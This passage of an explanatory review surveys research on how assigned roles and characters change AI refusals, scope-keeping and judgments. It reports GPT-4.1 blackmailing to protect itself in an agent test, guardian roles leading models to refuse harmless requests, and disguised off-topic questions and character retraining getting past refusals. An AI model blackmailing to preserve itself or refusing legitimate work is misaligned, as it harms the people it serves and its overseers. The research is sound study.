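score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

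Llama-3.3-70B accepted 99.62% of in-domain questions. It refused 69.73% of the plain out-of-domain questions and 4.21% of the disguised ones, so its average refusal rate is R = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97. Its score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

An ordinary average of A and R would be 68.3. The harmonic mean is lower because it is always closer to the smaller of the two numbers. A model that answers every question has A = 100 and R = 0, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 0. A model that refuses every question also gets a harmonic mean of 0. The harmonic mean therefore prevents a developer from getting a respectable score with an assistant that doesn't distinguish questions within its job from those outside it.

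However, the formula takes an ordinary average of the rates for plain and disguised questions, so it doesn't penalize imbalance between them. It also weights them equally, though most operators probably see many more people who wander off topic than people who disguise their questions. For those operators, the separate rates are more useful than the score.

### What the models did

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones, which are available only through their developers' services. The table lists the English results for all six closed models and some of the open ones, in order of score.

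| Model | In-domain questions accepted (%) | Plain out-of-domain questions refused (%) | Disguised questions refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 | 79.90 |
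| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

In their introduction, Lei and colleagues report that models missed an average of 12.24% of plain out-of-domain questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. The first figure is too low for the open models as a group. It matches the average for only the three large models they name alongside it (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B). Across the twelve models in their main comparison, the averages are about 30% and 74%.

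The best closed models did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of plain and disguised out-of-domain questions and accepted nearly all in-domain ones. But the researchers got Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5 to answer a coding question outside their assigned jobs by disguising it further.

All the models in the table date from September 2025 or earlier. OpenAI began retiring GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, though not from its API for developers, and introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship in July. The models in the table differ enough from one another that a newer model may not behave like its predecessor.

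A model with a high score can still behave in ways an operator would dislike. Mistral 24B had the highest score of the open models in the main comparison, yet it refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. For a bank whose customers mostly ask about banking, Qwen-3 235B would be the better choice despite its lower score, unless many of them disguise their questions.

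Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain out-of-domain questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones. This is the strangest result in the table, because the disguised questions should have been harder to recognise as out of domain. Perhaps the model treated a harmless exam question as something any assistant may answer, and refused the disguised versions because they looked like an attempt at manipulation.

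That possibility weakens one of Lei and colleagues' arguments for why their test matters. They argue that a model that answers a forbidden but harmless question has failed to follow its instructions, and that this signals a risk of more serious failures. The argument would be stronger if every model that answered plain forbidden questions also answered disguised ones, but Haiku's results suggest that answering a stray chemistry question and answering a disguised one can be separate failings. A model may also answer harmless questions but refuse, say, an unauthorised refund, which this benchmark doesn't test.

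### Reasoning and earlier turns

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to compare the question with their instructions. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of the Qwen-3 model with and without such reasoning, and concluded that it makes models worse at refusing. On average, the models refused 50% of plain out-of-domain questions with reasoning and 74% without it, but the 74% average also includes the 235B model, which was tested only without reasoning.

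The averages combine opposite effects. In five of the seven sizes, reasoning lowered refusals of plain questions, with the 32B model falling from 96.5% to 37.9%. The other two sizes, 4B and 30B, improved greatly, with gains on both plain and disguised questions. The 30B model went from 81.9% to 99.5% on plain questions and from 24.0% to 93.1% on disguised ones. The researchers list separate versions for reasoning and ordinary answers at these two sizes, but a single model at each of the other five. How developers train a model to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons, though two models are limited evidence.

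Earlier turns in the conversation also affected what a model treated as in scope. In a test of a human-resources assistant, the researchers first gave each model a disguised question that it was likely to answer, then asked a new out-of-domain question. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain out-of-domain questions when they came first, but only 53.0% when they followed a disguised question. The refusal rate fell from 87.6% to 58.7% for Phi-4 15B and from 99.9% to 80.6% for Qwen-3 30B. Mistral 24B and Gemma-3 27B barely changed on plain questions, but all five models became much more likely to answer further disguised ones.

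The system prompt was the same before and after. A likely explanation is that a model continues the pattern of the conversation, so one off-topic answer makes another more likely. Ordinary banking questions had a similar but weaker effect. When several of them came before an out-of-domain question, most of the models acting as BankHelper were somewhat less likely to refuse it, although Qwen-3's refusal rate stayed at around 99%.

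Refusal rates also depend heavily on the job. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 68.9% of disguised questions when they came first, compared with an average of 4.21% across all 21 assistants. A company that looks only at the average could badly misjudge how often its own assistant refuses such questions.

Lei and colleagues also ran the benchmark in Chinese and Hindi. Many models refused more of the disguised questions in Hindi than in English, with Qwen-3 235B's refusal rate rising from 28.7% to 61.6%. In several cases the increase came from a general tendency to refuse. Phi-4-mini, for example, refused 98.4% of the disguised questions in Hindi but also more than half of the in-domain ones.

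### Reminding the model of its job

The researchers tried two ways to improve refusals without retraining, both of which add text after the user's question. One tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The other asks it for the shortest version of what the user wants to know, which should remove any wording that disguises the question.

Reminding Llama-3.3 70B of its system prompt raised its refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. It still accepted 98.3% of in-domain questions, so its score rose from 53.9 to 95.0. Restating the question raised the score to 77.3. Llama could evidently interpret the limits in its prompt correctly, since the same prompt worked far better with a reminder.

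The reminder worked less well on other models. Gemma-3 27B also refused more disguised questions, but it accepted only 37% of in-domain questions, down from 74%, and its score fell from 63.9 to 51.2. Mistral 24B improved in English but accepted only 19% of in-domain questions in Hindi. Among the closed models, GPT-5 gained about three points from either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained about four points from restating the question but lost more than eight from the reminder, which cut its acceptance of in-domain questions from 97% to 57%.

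Besides the reminder, the added text in both versions told the model to decide whether to respond or refuse, and to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Having to decide might improve refusals by itself, or might push an already cautious model towards "No". The researchers did not test the decision step alone, so the gains can be attributed only to the added text as a whole.

### Training a model to a scope

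A developer can also train the limit into the model. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with prompting, which worked much less well then than it did in the best models of 2025. They used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each experiment they chose one or more kinds of task to permit, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and trained the model to reject the rest. The standard set-up had 2,048 examples each of requests to permit and requests to reject.

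The prompt-only version told the model that it was an assistant that answers only requests about the permitted task, and gave it a set sentence for refusing everything else. The trained versions kept this prompt and added one of several methods, of which two did best:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example answers. For permitted requests, these were the correct answers. For all others, the example answer was a refusal.
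- *Circuit Breakers*, a method that other researchers had designed to stop dangerous outputs, changes the numerical states inside the model.

Circuit Breakers minimises two quantities at once. Let h(x) be the model's internal state for request x before training, and h′(x) the state after it. For permitted requests, the training minimises ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖², the squared distance between the two states, so the model keeps processing these requests as before. For requests to reject, it minimises max{0, cos(h(x), h′(x))}. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes the new state away from the old one until the cosine reaches 0. The model can then no longer produce its usual answer, and its output on such requests breaks down, whereas fine-tuning teaches the model a polite refusal.

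The most demanding test used kinds of request that were absent from the training examples, because no developer can list everything that users might ask. When the permitted tasks were a mix of classification and writing, the model rejected 42% of these unfamiliar requests with only a system prompt, and Circuit Breakers raised this to 79%. When the permitted tasks were mathematics and programming, the rate rose from 28% to 96%. Circuit Breakers did not increase the share of requests wrongly rejected, which stayed at about 10% in the first case and 16% in the second.

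Fine-tuning worked best when the examples of requests to reject were varied, and Circuit Breakers did relatively better when the examples lacked variety. Yunis and colleagues often got the advantages of both by fine-tuning first and then applying Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning also made the model better at its job. On the mixture of classification and writing tasks, it scored 0.46 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.25 for the model that had only the prompt.

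Lei and colleagues had much less success with fine-tuning. They trained two models on 2,000 questions, half in-domain and half out-of-domain, for ten assistants. Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 63.8 to 58.2. Qwen-3 4B almost stopped refusing. Its refusal rate on plain out-of-domain questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%, and its score fell from 50.9 to 8.9.

The two teams were teaching different skills, which may explain the difference. A model in the 2024 study had to learn one fixed boundary from examples, while Lei and colleagues wanted a model that could read a new boundary from whatever system prompt it received. Their training data may also have made this harder. They collected the example answers to in-domain questions by asking the models with no system prompt, so half of the training taught the model to answer as if the prompt were not there.

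Training may still be worthwhile for a company with one stable job and plenty of examples. But it fixes the boundary in the model itself, so a bank that wanted its assistant to start answering questions about mortgages would have to retrain it, whereas an operator who relies on a prompt can change a sentence. Anthropic also warns that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were refusing most out-of-domain questions with only a prompt to restrict them. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the 2024 finding that prompting is not enough does not hold for every later model.

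### Do these tests show how a model reads a role?

A serious objection to using any of these results as evidence about roles is that the prompts also set explicit limits. BankHelper's prompt forbids unrelated information, instructs the model to refuse all off-topic requests and supplies the exact refusal. The prompt in the 2024 study contains the word "only" and a rule for everything else. A model that declines a chemistry question under such a prompt is obeying a stated limit, and it might have declined just as readily if the prompt had banned chemistry without assigning a job.

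The objection applies to all the scores given so far, though a ban on "unrelated" information still leaves the model some room for interpretation. Suppose a BookingBot user asks whether to stop taking blood-pressure tablets before a flight to Lisbon. The question is about a trip but not about accommodation. If the model treats it as unrelated, its instructions are to apologize and say nothing more, even though the user may be about to do something risky. OffTopicEval contains few such cases because the researchers selected questions unconnected to the assistant's field.

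Another experiment by Lei and colleagues comes closer to testing an implied limit. They divided the system prompts into their eight parts and ran the benchmark with only the first part, then with the first two, and so on up to the full prompt. In the BankHelper and BookingBot prompts they reproduce, the ban on unrelated topics first appears in the fourth part. The first three parts describe the assistant and its tasks. They include some specific limits, such as that BankHelper gives no tax advice, but none that excludes a question about astronomy. If the other prompts have the same layout, a model that refuses an unrelated question when given only these parts has inferred the limit from the job.

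The table shows the percentage of plain out-of-domain questions that each of five open models refused as the prompt grew. The prompt in each column includes everything from the columns to its left.

| Model | Opening only | + role and allowed tasks | + forbidden behaviour | + rules against manipulation | + fixed apology | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 18.4 | 19.6 | 32.6 | 73.5 | 84.6 | 70.7 |
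| Qwen-3 30B | 29.8 | 35.1 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Phi-4 15B | 44.4 | 49.9 | 54.4 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 84.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 94.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 88.9 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The models varied widely in how they treated questions unrelated to their assigned job. Even without a general ban on such questions in the prompt, Gemma and Mistral refused nearly all of them, in line with OpenAI's recipe example. Llama answered about four out of five until the prompt included a ban.

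Some of these refusals have nothing to do with the job, because a few of the models also refuse many in-domain questions. Subtracting the in-domain refusal rate from the out-of-domain rate gives an estimate of the job's effect. With only the opening of the prompt, Qwen refused 29.8% of out-of-domain questions and 23.0% of in-domain ones, a difference of about seven percentage points. The difference was about 18 points for Llama, 40 for Phi-4, 64 for Gemma and 79 for Mistral. These estimates are rough because the in-domain questions came from a different source and may differ in other ways.

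The fourth part, which introduced the ban on unrelated topics, had a surprisingly small effect, adding 13 points for Llama, nine for Qwen and less than five for the others. The next part, on resisting manipulation, added far more in the three models that still had room to improve, including 41 points for Llama. In BankHelper's prompt, the ban is one item in a list of forbidden behaviour, while the part on manipulation instructs the model to stay strictly within a named set of topics. Repetition may also have helped, because the limit had by then appeared more than once.

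Stated limits made more difference to disguised questions. With only the first three parts of the prompt, Mistral refused 22.7% of these and the other four models less than 4%. With the full prompt, Mistral refused 76.6%, but it also refused 28% of legitimate questions, up from 9% with the opening alone. An operator who expects few disguised questions might therefore do better with a short description of the job than with a long list of prohibitions, at least with Mistral.

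Small differences in this experiment are not reliable. The full prompt should match the one in the main test, yet Qwen accepted 71.2% of in-domain questions here and 84.6% in the main test. The experiment also has no condition without a system prompt, and each added part makes the prompt longer as well as stricter. These problems could not explain the gap between Llama and Mistral, but they make the effect of any single part uncertain.

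Whether refusal is the right answer here is also debatable. The full prompt forbids answering an astronomy question, but the benchmark also counts an answer as a failure when the model is given only the opening, which has no explicit rule against it. OpenAI's recipe example supports that scoring. Under Anthropic's general principles, a brief, harmless answer might be acceptable if the operator seemed unlikely to object, so Llama's low refusal rate could reflect a generous reading of the job rather than a poor one.

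OpenAI has released 596 test prompts that cover every policy section of its *Model Spec*, so they should cover the rule on the spirit of a developer's instructions. The prompts are spread over 225 points, an average of fewer than three each. That is enough to reveal a gross failure on one point, but far too few to measure how often a model assumes an unstated limit on its job, or how closely a question must relate to the job for the model to answer it.

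## Experiments with characters: what a role should know and what it refuses

A single-job role limits an assistant's topics, while a character role also limits what the model could plausibly know. Suppose a system prompt casts a model as a physician in fourteenth-century Paris, and a user asks what causes a fever. The model has learned about bacteria and antibiotics, but no physician then had heard of either. It could attribute the fever to an imbalance of the four humours, as such a physician might have done. It could also give the modern explanation in old-fashioned language, or drop the character. A novelist would probably want the first answer and the parent of a sick child the last, but the system prompt doesn't show who is asking.

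A character may also change what a model refuses. A headmistress and a film villain would respond differently to a request for help with a crime, and a model imitating them might too.

### How RoleMRC tests a character's knowledge

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *RoleMRC*, a large benchmark centered on the limits of characters. They had GPT-4o expand one-sentence descriptions of people into profiles, each with a name, skills, a way of speaking, a past, and a section on what the character can't do or doesn't know. One of the 10,200 profiles describes Evan Brightcode, a front-end web developer who may not give in-depth advice on databases or servers.

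The questions come from a collection of about 800,000, each with short passages that may contain the answer. For each profile, software found the question closest to it in meaning and the question furthest from it. After a review, the researchers treated the closest question as within the character's knowledge and the furthest as beyond it. For Jessica Thompson, a local business owner, the closest question was about resilience and the furthest was about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

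Characters should use their own voice to answer questions within their knowledge. For questions beyond it, the training data contain refusals, in which the character says the question is outside their knowledge and skills, and attempts, in which the character admits this but tries to answer anyway.

Closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to what a person knows. Many business owners can convert a temperature, and one who claimed not to know how would seem odd. RoleMRC also puts the passages in the model's prompt, so it tests whether the model withholds an answer it could read there. It can't show whether a role makes facts from training harder to recall.

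The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model marked correct in three of the tests. Lu and colleagues made the last two models by training base models on RoleMRC's examples mixed with other data.

| Model | Respects the character's knowledge limits | Responds correctly when the user lifts the limit | Obeys a ban in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.17 | 61.25 | 35.71 |
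| GPT-4o | 67.67 | 54.75 | 28.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.17 | 48.75 | 9.52 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 76.33 | 51.00 | 19.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.67 | 54.25 | 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.50 | 52.50 | 19.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained on RoleMRC | 74.67 | 90.50 | 83.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on RoleMRC | 72.83 | 86.75 | 90.48 |

In the first test, a model gets a point for correctly answering a question within the character's knowledge or for refusing one beyond it. The training data contain equal numbers of both kinds of question. If the test does too, a model that ignored the character's limits and answered everything correctly would score about 50%, so most of these models respected those limits only some of the time. The single score also doesn't show which mistake a model made, whereas Lei and colleagues reported the two kinds of error separately for single-job assistants.

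In the second test, after the character has refused, the user declares that its knowledge is now limitless and tells it to answer again, in effect assigning an all-knowing persona. If the character refused because the question was beyond its knowledge, the model should now answer. If it refused because the passages didn't contain the answer, the model should refuse again, since the new persona doesn't change the passages. A model that always answered, or always refused, would score about 50% if the two cases were equally common. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models without RoleMRC training scored between 49% and 55%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. They seem to have had little ability to tell a limit of the role from a limit of the evidence, a problem that training on examples largely solved.

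In the third test, the question suits the character, but the system prompt also contains a ban, such as an instruction to answer only questions about the weather. The model should follow the ban. Most of the models answered anyway, and Qwen2.5 7B obeyed the ban only 7% of the time. Perhaps a detailed profile outweighs a one-line restriction, or perhaps the prompt confused the models, because the text of the ban also describes the model as "a helpful AI assistant" rather than as the character. All the scores on this test are multiples of 1/42, so it probably has only 42 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Lei and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 obeyed stated limits much better.

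The medieval physician is a harder case than Evan Brightcode, who can truthfully say that medicine isn't his field. The physician believes he knows what causes a fever, so a faithful portrayal would give a confident but false answer. RoleMRC's scoring rewards only correct answers and refusals, so that portrayal would earn no credit.

### Guardian roles that make models refuse more

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, tried to make models safer by giving them the roles of people who look after others. Their argument is partly theoretical. A good answer y to a request x depends on the relevant values, v, and on an understanding of the situation, c. A written list of principles supplies a fixed set of values and no understanding of when they apply. A role r supplies both:

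P(y | x, r) = P(y | x, v_r, c_r)

With an ideal role, v_r and c_r are exactly what the situation requires, so the role necessarily does better than an incomplete list. But the proof assumes that such a role exists and that the model interprets it correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether "mother" works better than a list of rules.

In the main experiment, the system prompt told the model that in private it was also a mother and a school principal, and that it would not give answers that went against "the values and professional conduct of these roles". In a second version, critics prompted with the same roles reviewed each draft and returned it with comments if they found it unsafe, for up to two rounds. For comparison, the researchers tried a list of safety principles.

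The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | No role | List of principles | Role alone | Role with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
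| Qwen3 235B | 34.8 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 3.0 |

The role alone reduced unsafe answers in all five models, by 19 to 38 percentage points. However, it clearly beat the list of principles in only two of them, and did worse than the list in DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma. The best results required critics. DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers fell to 3.6% when the critics took the roles of the mother and the principal, but only to 32.0% when they used the principles instead. On this evidence, a role seems to help a model more when it reviews an answer than when it writes one.

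Zhou and colleagues suggest that mothers and principals work well as roles because content that is safe for children is generally safe. Their comparison of 29 single roles gives this explanation little support. On SafeEdit, another set of harmful requests, Qwen3 8B gave safe answers 54.0% of the time with no role and 73.0% to 78.5% of the time with a role, depending on which one. "Scientist" tied with "mother" for the highest score, and "engineering director" scored half a point lower. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which implies about 200 requests, so "mother" and "engineering director" differed by a single answer.

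The ban on answering against a role's values may account for part of the improvement, since it adds a safety instruction to the role. But naming an ethical theory helped much less. "Deontology" scored 65.5%, "virtue ethics" 63.0%, and "consequentialism" 54.0%, the same as no role. If those prompts contained the same ban, it can't explain the whole effect. Perhaps any respectable occupation makes this model more careful, whether or not the job involves looking after anyone.

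The same roles also reduced blackmail when GPT-4.1 was tested as an agent that could use it to protect itself. When the agent could exploit an extramarital affair, the principal role cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. When the secret was a bribe, combining the mother and principal roles cut the rate from 36% to 8%.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model also refuses harmless requests in guardian roles, but one of their examples suggests that it might. When asked how someone might try to discredit legitimate voices of dissent, the model with the list of principles described misinformation and censorship in general terms. In the guardian roles, it refused and cited its values as a mother and a school principal. The researchers count the refusal as the better response, but a journalist or a history student could have a good reason to ask. The safety tests would need to include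 harmless requests to show how often this happens.

### Characters that make models refuse less

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama-3-8B separately on material for each of 95 characters. The characters came from RoleBench, a collection of role-playing data that includes film villains as well as figures such as Stephen Hawking. The researchers gave the original and retrained models 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.46% of them, and the retrained models refused an average of 74.78%.

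Refusal rates varied widely by character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%, respectively.

Some of the average drop may come from the retraining itself rather than the characters. Earlier research found that retraining a model can weaken its refusals even when the new examples are harmless, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary text without a character. The gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is better evidence that the character matters, because both models were trained to role-play.

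The effect also depended on the model. In a comparison of ten characters across three models, retraining reduced refusals of the same requests from 98.5% to 76.4% in Llama-3-8B, from 99.0% to 88.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.4% to 93.1% in Gemma-2-9B.

Playing a character well doesn't have to cost so much. Zhao and colleagues devised a method that looks for the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. For each example, it computes two scores, both relative to the original model. One measures how much more probable the reply becomes when the model has the character's profile, and the other how much more probable it becomes when the model also has unsafe guidelines. If the second score is higher, the method treats the example as risky. Training then minimises

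L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

where L_CE rewards the model for learning to reproduce the character's replies, L_KL penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour on the risky examples, and λ sets the balance. The method marked 41% of Gaston's examples as risky and 20% of Stephen Hawking's. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the average refusal rate for the ten characters from 76.4% to 92.5%, with no loss in the role-playing score.

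These results concern retrained models, whereas most operators assign a character in the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested a profile in the prompt and found that it slightly improved the model's role-playing, but they report no refusal rate for it.

### Does a character last through a long conversation?

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned characters through system prompts alone and tested refusals directly. Their eight characters included Gaston, Queen Catherine, HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and Michael Scott (the manager in the American version of *The Office*). They tested seven models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also ran each without a character as a baseline.

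The team had each model hold conversations of more than 100 rounds to see how the effects change over time. In half of these, the user interviewed the character, asking questions such as what its favourite book was. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The team repeated each conversation with the questions in a different order.

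The team cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and added the test questions at each cut, because holding a new conversation for every question would have been too expensive. For a conversation of t rounds, the cuts came after round ⌊i·t / 9⌋, for i from 0 to 9. The same question therefore appears after histories of different lengths, so differences between the answers reflect the history.

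The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined over the conversation, more steeply when the user asked for practical help than when the user interviewed the character. Their personality traits and wording moved towards those of the same model without a character. By the final round, software that looks for words typical of one group of answers found 41% fewer patterns separating the answers given with a character from those given without one. The conversations were short enough for the models to process in full, so the system prompt was still there at the end. Larger models kept their characters better, but all the models lost some fidelity.

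Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the accumulated text dilutes the influence of the persona description. The model's own earlier answers may also contribute, as they seemed to in Lei and colleagues' work, where models became more likely to answer off-topic questions after answering one. Researchers have linked a direction in models' internal states to the default assistant persona, and this direction may also be relevant.

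Models with a character generally followed instructions less well than models without one, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that a role makes models break more formatting constraints. As the character faded during the interviews, the quality of answers to general instructions gradually rose towards the baseline. When the user made practical requests, quality rose at first and then fell. It also fell in models without a character, so the decline probably comes from the long conversation rather than the role. On a stricter test with checkable constraints, models with a character remained less accurate in most rounds and did not steadily improve in either type of conversation.

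To test refusals, the team used XSTest, a set of unsafe questions and harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models with a character answered more of the unsafe questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the baseline did.

As the conversations went on, the models with a character refused more unsafe questions and came closer to the baseline. But in the interviews, they also refused more harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, a witch from a television drama, at first answered a harmless question about how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

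Some refusals of harmless requests also came from the character rather than from any concern about safety. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash with no character to play explained where she lives in the cartoons. When playing Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, it replied that it wasn't a Disney character's assistant and wouldn't hand out anyone's address. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish this reply from a refusal on safety grounds.

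The team calculated that their conversations of more than 100 rounds were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so the results from earlier rounds are more relevant to most users. They also tested only fictional characters. They point out that a tutor told to teach by asking questions might start giving the answers, which would defeat its purpose even if every answer were correct. Job roles may fade in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do, or how quickly.

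### Staying in character and helping the user

In all four studies, researchers decided in advance how the model ought to respond and relied largely on other models to judge whether it did. None of the studies measures what happens to a user who has a real problem. RoleMRC has no condition without a role, so it can't show how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character. The other three have such a condition, but none adds an irrelevant detail to the persona, such as a favourite colour, to check whether any extra persona text would have a similar effect.

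Fidelity measures give a model a higher score when it keeps to what its character would know. This makes sense in a game or a history lesson, where a medieval physician who recommends antibiotics spoils the scene. But it is a poor standard when the user wants advice, because the most useful part of the answer may be something the character couldn't know.

The pharmacist in the blood-pressure example seems to avoid this conflict, since a pharmacist should know about stopping a tablet. The conflict returns if the user has already stopped and asks whether their travel insurance still covers them in Lisbon. Under RoleMRC's rule, the pharmacist could get full marks for saying that insurance is beyond her knowledge. A more useful answer would warn that a change in medication can affect cover and suggest contacting the insurer before Friday. Extra details in the persona can make the conflict worse.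 If the system prompt sets the pharmacy in 1890, long before modern blood-pressure tablets, a faithful character wouldn't recognise the medicine.

For the insurance question, the pharmacist could often reasonably compromise with an answer like RoleMRC's "attempts", saying that insurance isn't her field and then passing on what the model knows. RoleMRC includes such answers in its training data, but its test of knowledge limits gives credit for them only when the user has insisted on an answer.

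Users can also lift the limit themselves by telling the model to forget the role, but first they have to suspect that the model is leaving something out because of it. Someone who doesn't know that suddenly stopping some blood-pressure tablets can be dangerous has no reason to ask.

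## Experiments that change who is asked and who the question is about

A character role tells the model who it is for a whole conversation. Smaller changes of wording, even a single pronoun, can also affect an answer. Suppose someone has opened a letter addressed to their flatmate and wants to know whether that was wrong. A prompt can present the same facts differently in at least three ways:

- Who tells the story: "I opened my flatmate's letter" or "Someone opened their flatmate's letter".
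- Whose part the model takes: an outsider's, or a participant's ("Imagine that you are the flatmate").
- What the question asks for: "Was it right?", "Do people do this?" or "Would you do it?"

Researchers have used "first person" for all three, which makes their results easy to confuse. A prompt can also combine these changes, as in "I opened my flatmate's letter. Would you have done the same?"

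### Stories told as "I" or "they"

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the originals and the rewrites. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

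Trivial edits, such as changing the weather described in the text, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen.

The pronoun can't explain most of that figure, because the original posts were already in the first person. One of the two point-of-view rewrites kept "I", removed all mention of Reddit and ended with "Am I at fault?" It still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other, which told the story about "the main person", changed 27.3%, six percentage points more. Both rewrites also removed the forum's slang, and their prompts replaced its verdict abbreviations with plainer labels. Models have probably been trained on a lot of Reddit text, so the slang and labels might influence the verdict.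 Comparing the two rewrites of each post with each other would isolate the pronoun better than comparing each with the original.

With the new point of view, verdicts tended to shift from blaming one side alone to blaming both sides or neither. The models' explanations also became very slightly more assertive, especially in the third person. The balance of confident words ("clearly") over tentative ones ("perhaps") rose by less than one word per thousand.

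Other rewrites added or replaced a sentence to make the narrator look better or worse, and changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. After the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, a small effect but the opposite of what would be expected from sycophantic models.

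### How the prompt asks for the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left some posts untouched and changed only the instructions. When the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. When the model received the post without instructions, 55% changed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such changes matter more than anything in the story. That comparison isn't quite fair for the two milder changes, because these figures come from 100 posts that the researchers chose to give equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party alone, and those were the hardest to shift. The sample therefore has a larger share of easily shifted verdicts than the collection used for the point-of-view test.

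Removing the instructions had by far the largest effect, and it changed the kind of answer as well as the verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. The share of responses blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of responses gave no verdict. These exact shares are uncertain because another model categorized the free-form answers, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time. Agreement was good on the simpler question of whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

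The standard prompt began with "You are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", which is itself a role. Without this role and the list of verdicts, the models largely stopped treating blame as part of the task. People who ask a chatbot to judge their own situation seldom include such instructions, so tests that force a choice may exaggerate how often chatbots tell these users they are in the wrong.

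### Opinions that belong to "me", "them" or "us"

Factual questions have right and wrong answers, so researchers can tell when a user's opinion has misled the model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models exam questions from MMLU and had the user endorse a wrong answer each time. After a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

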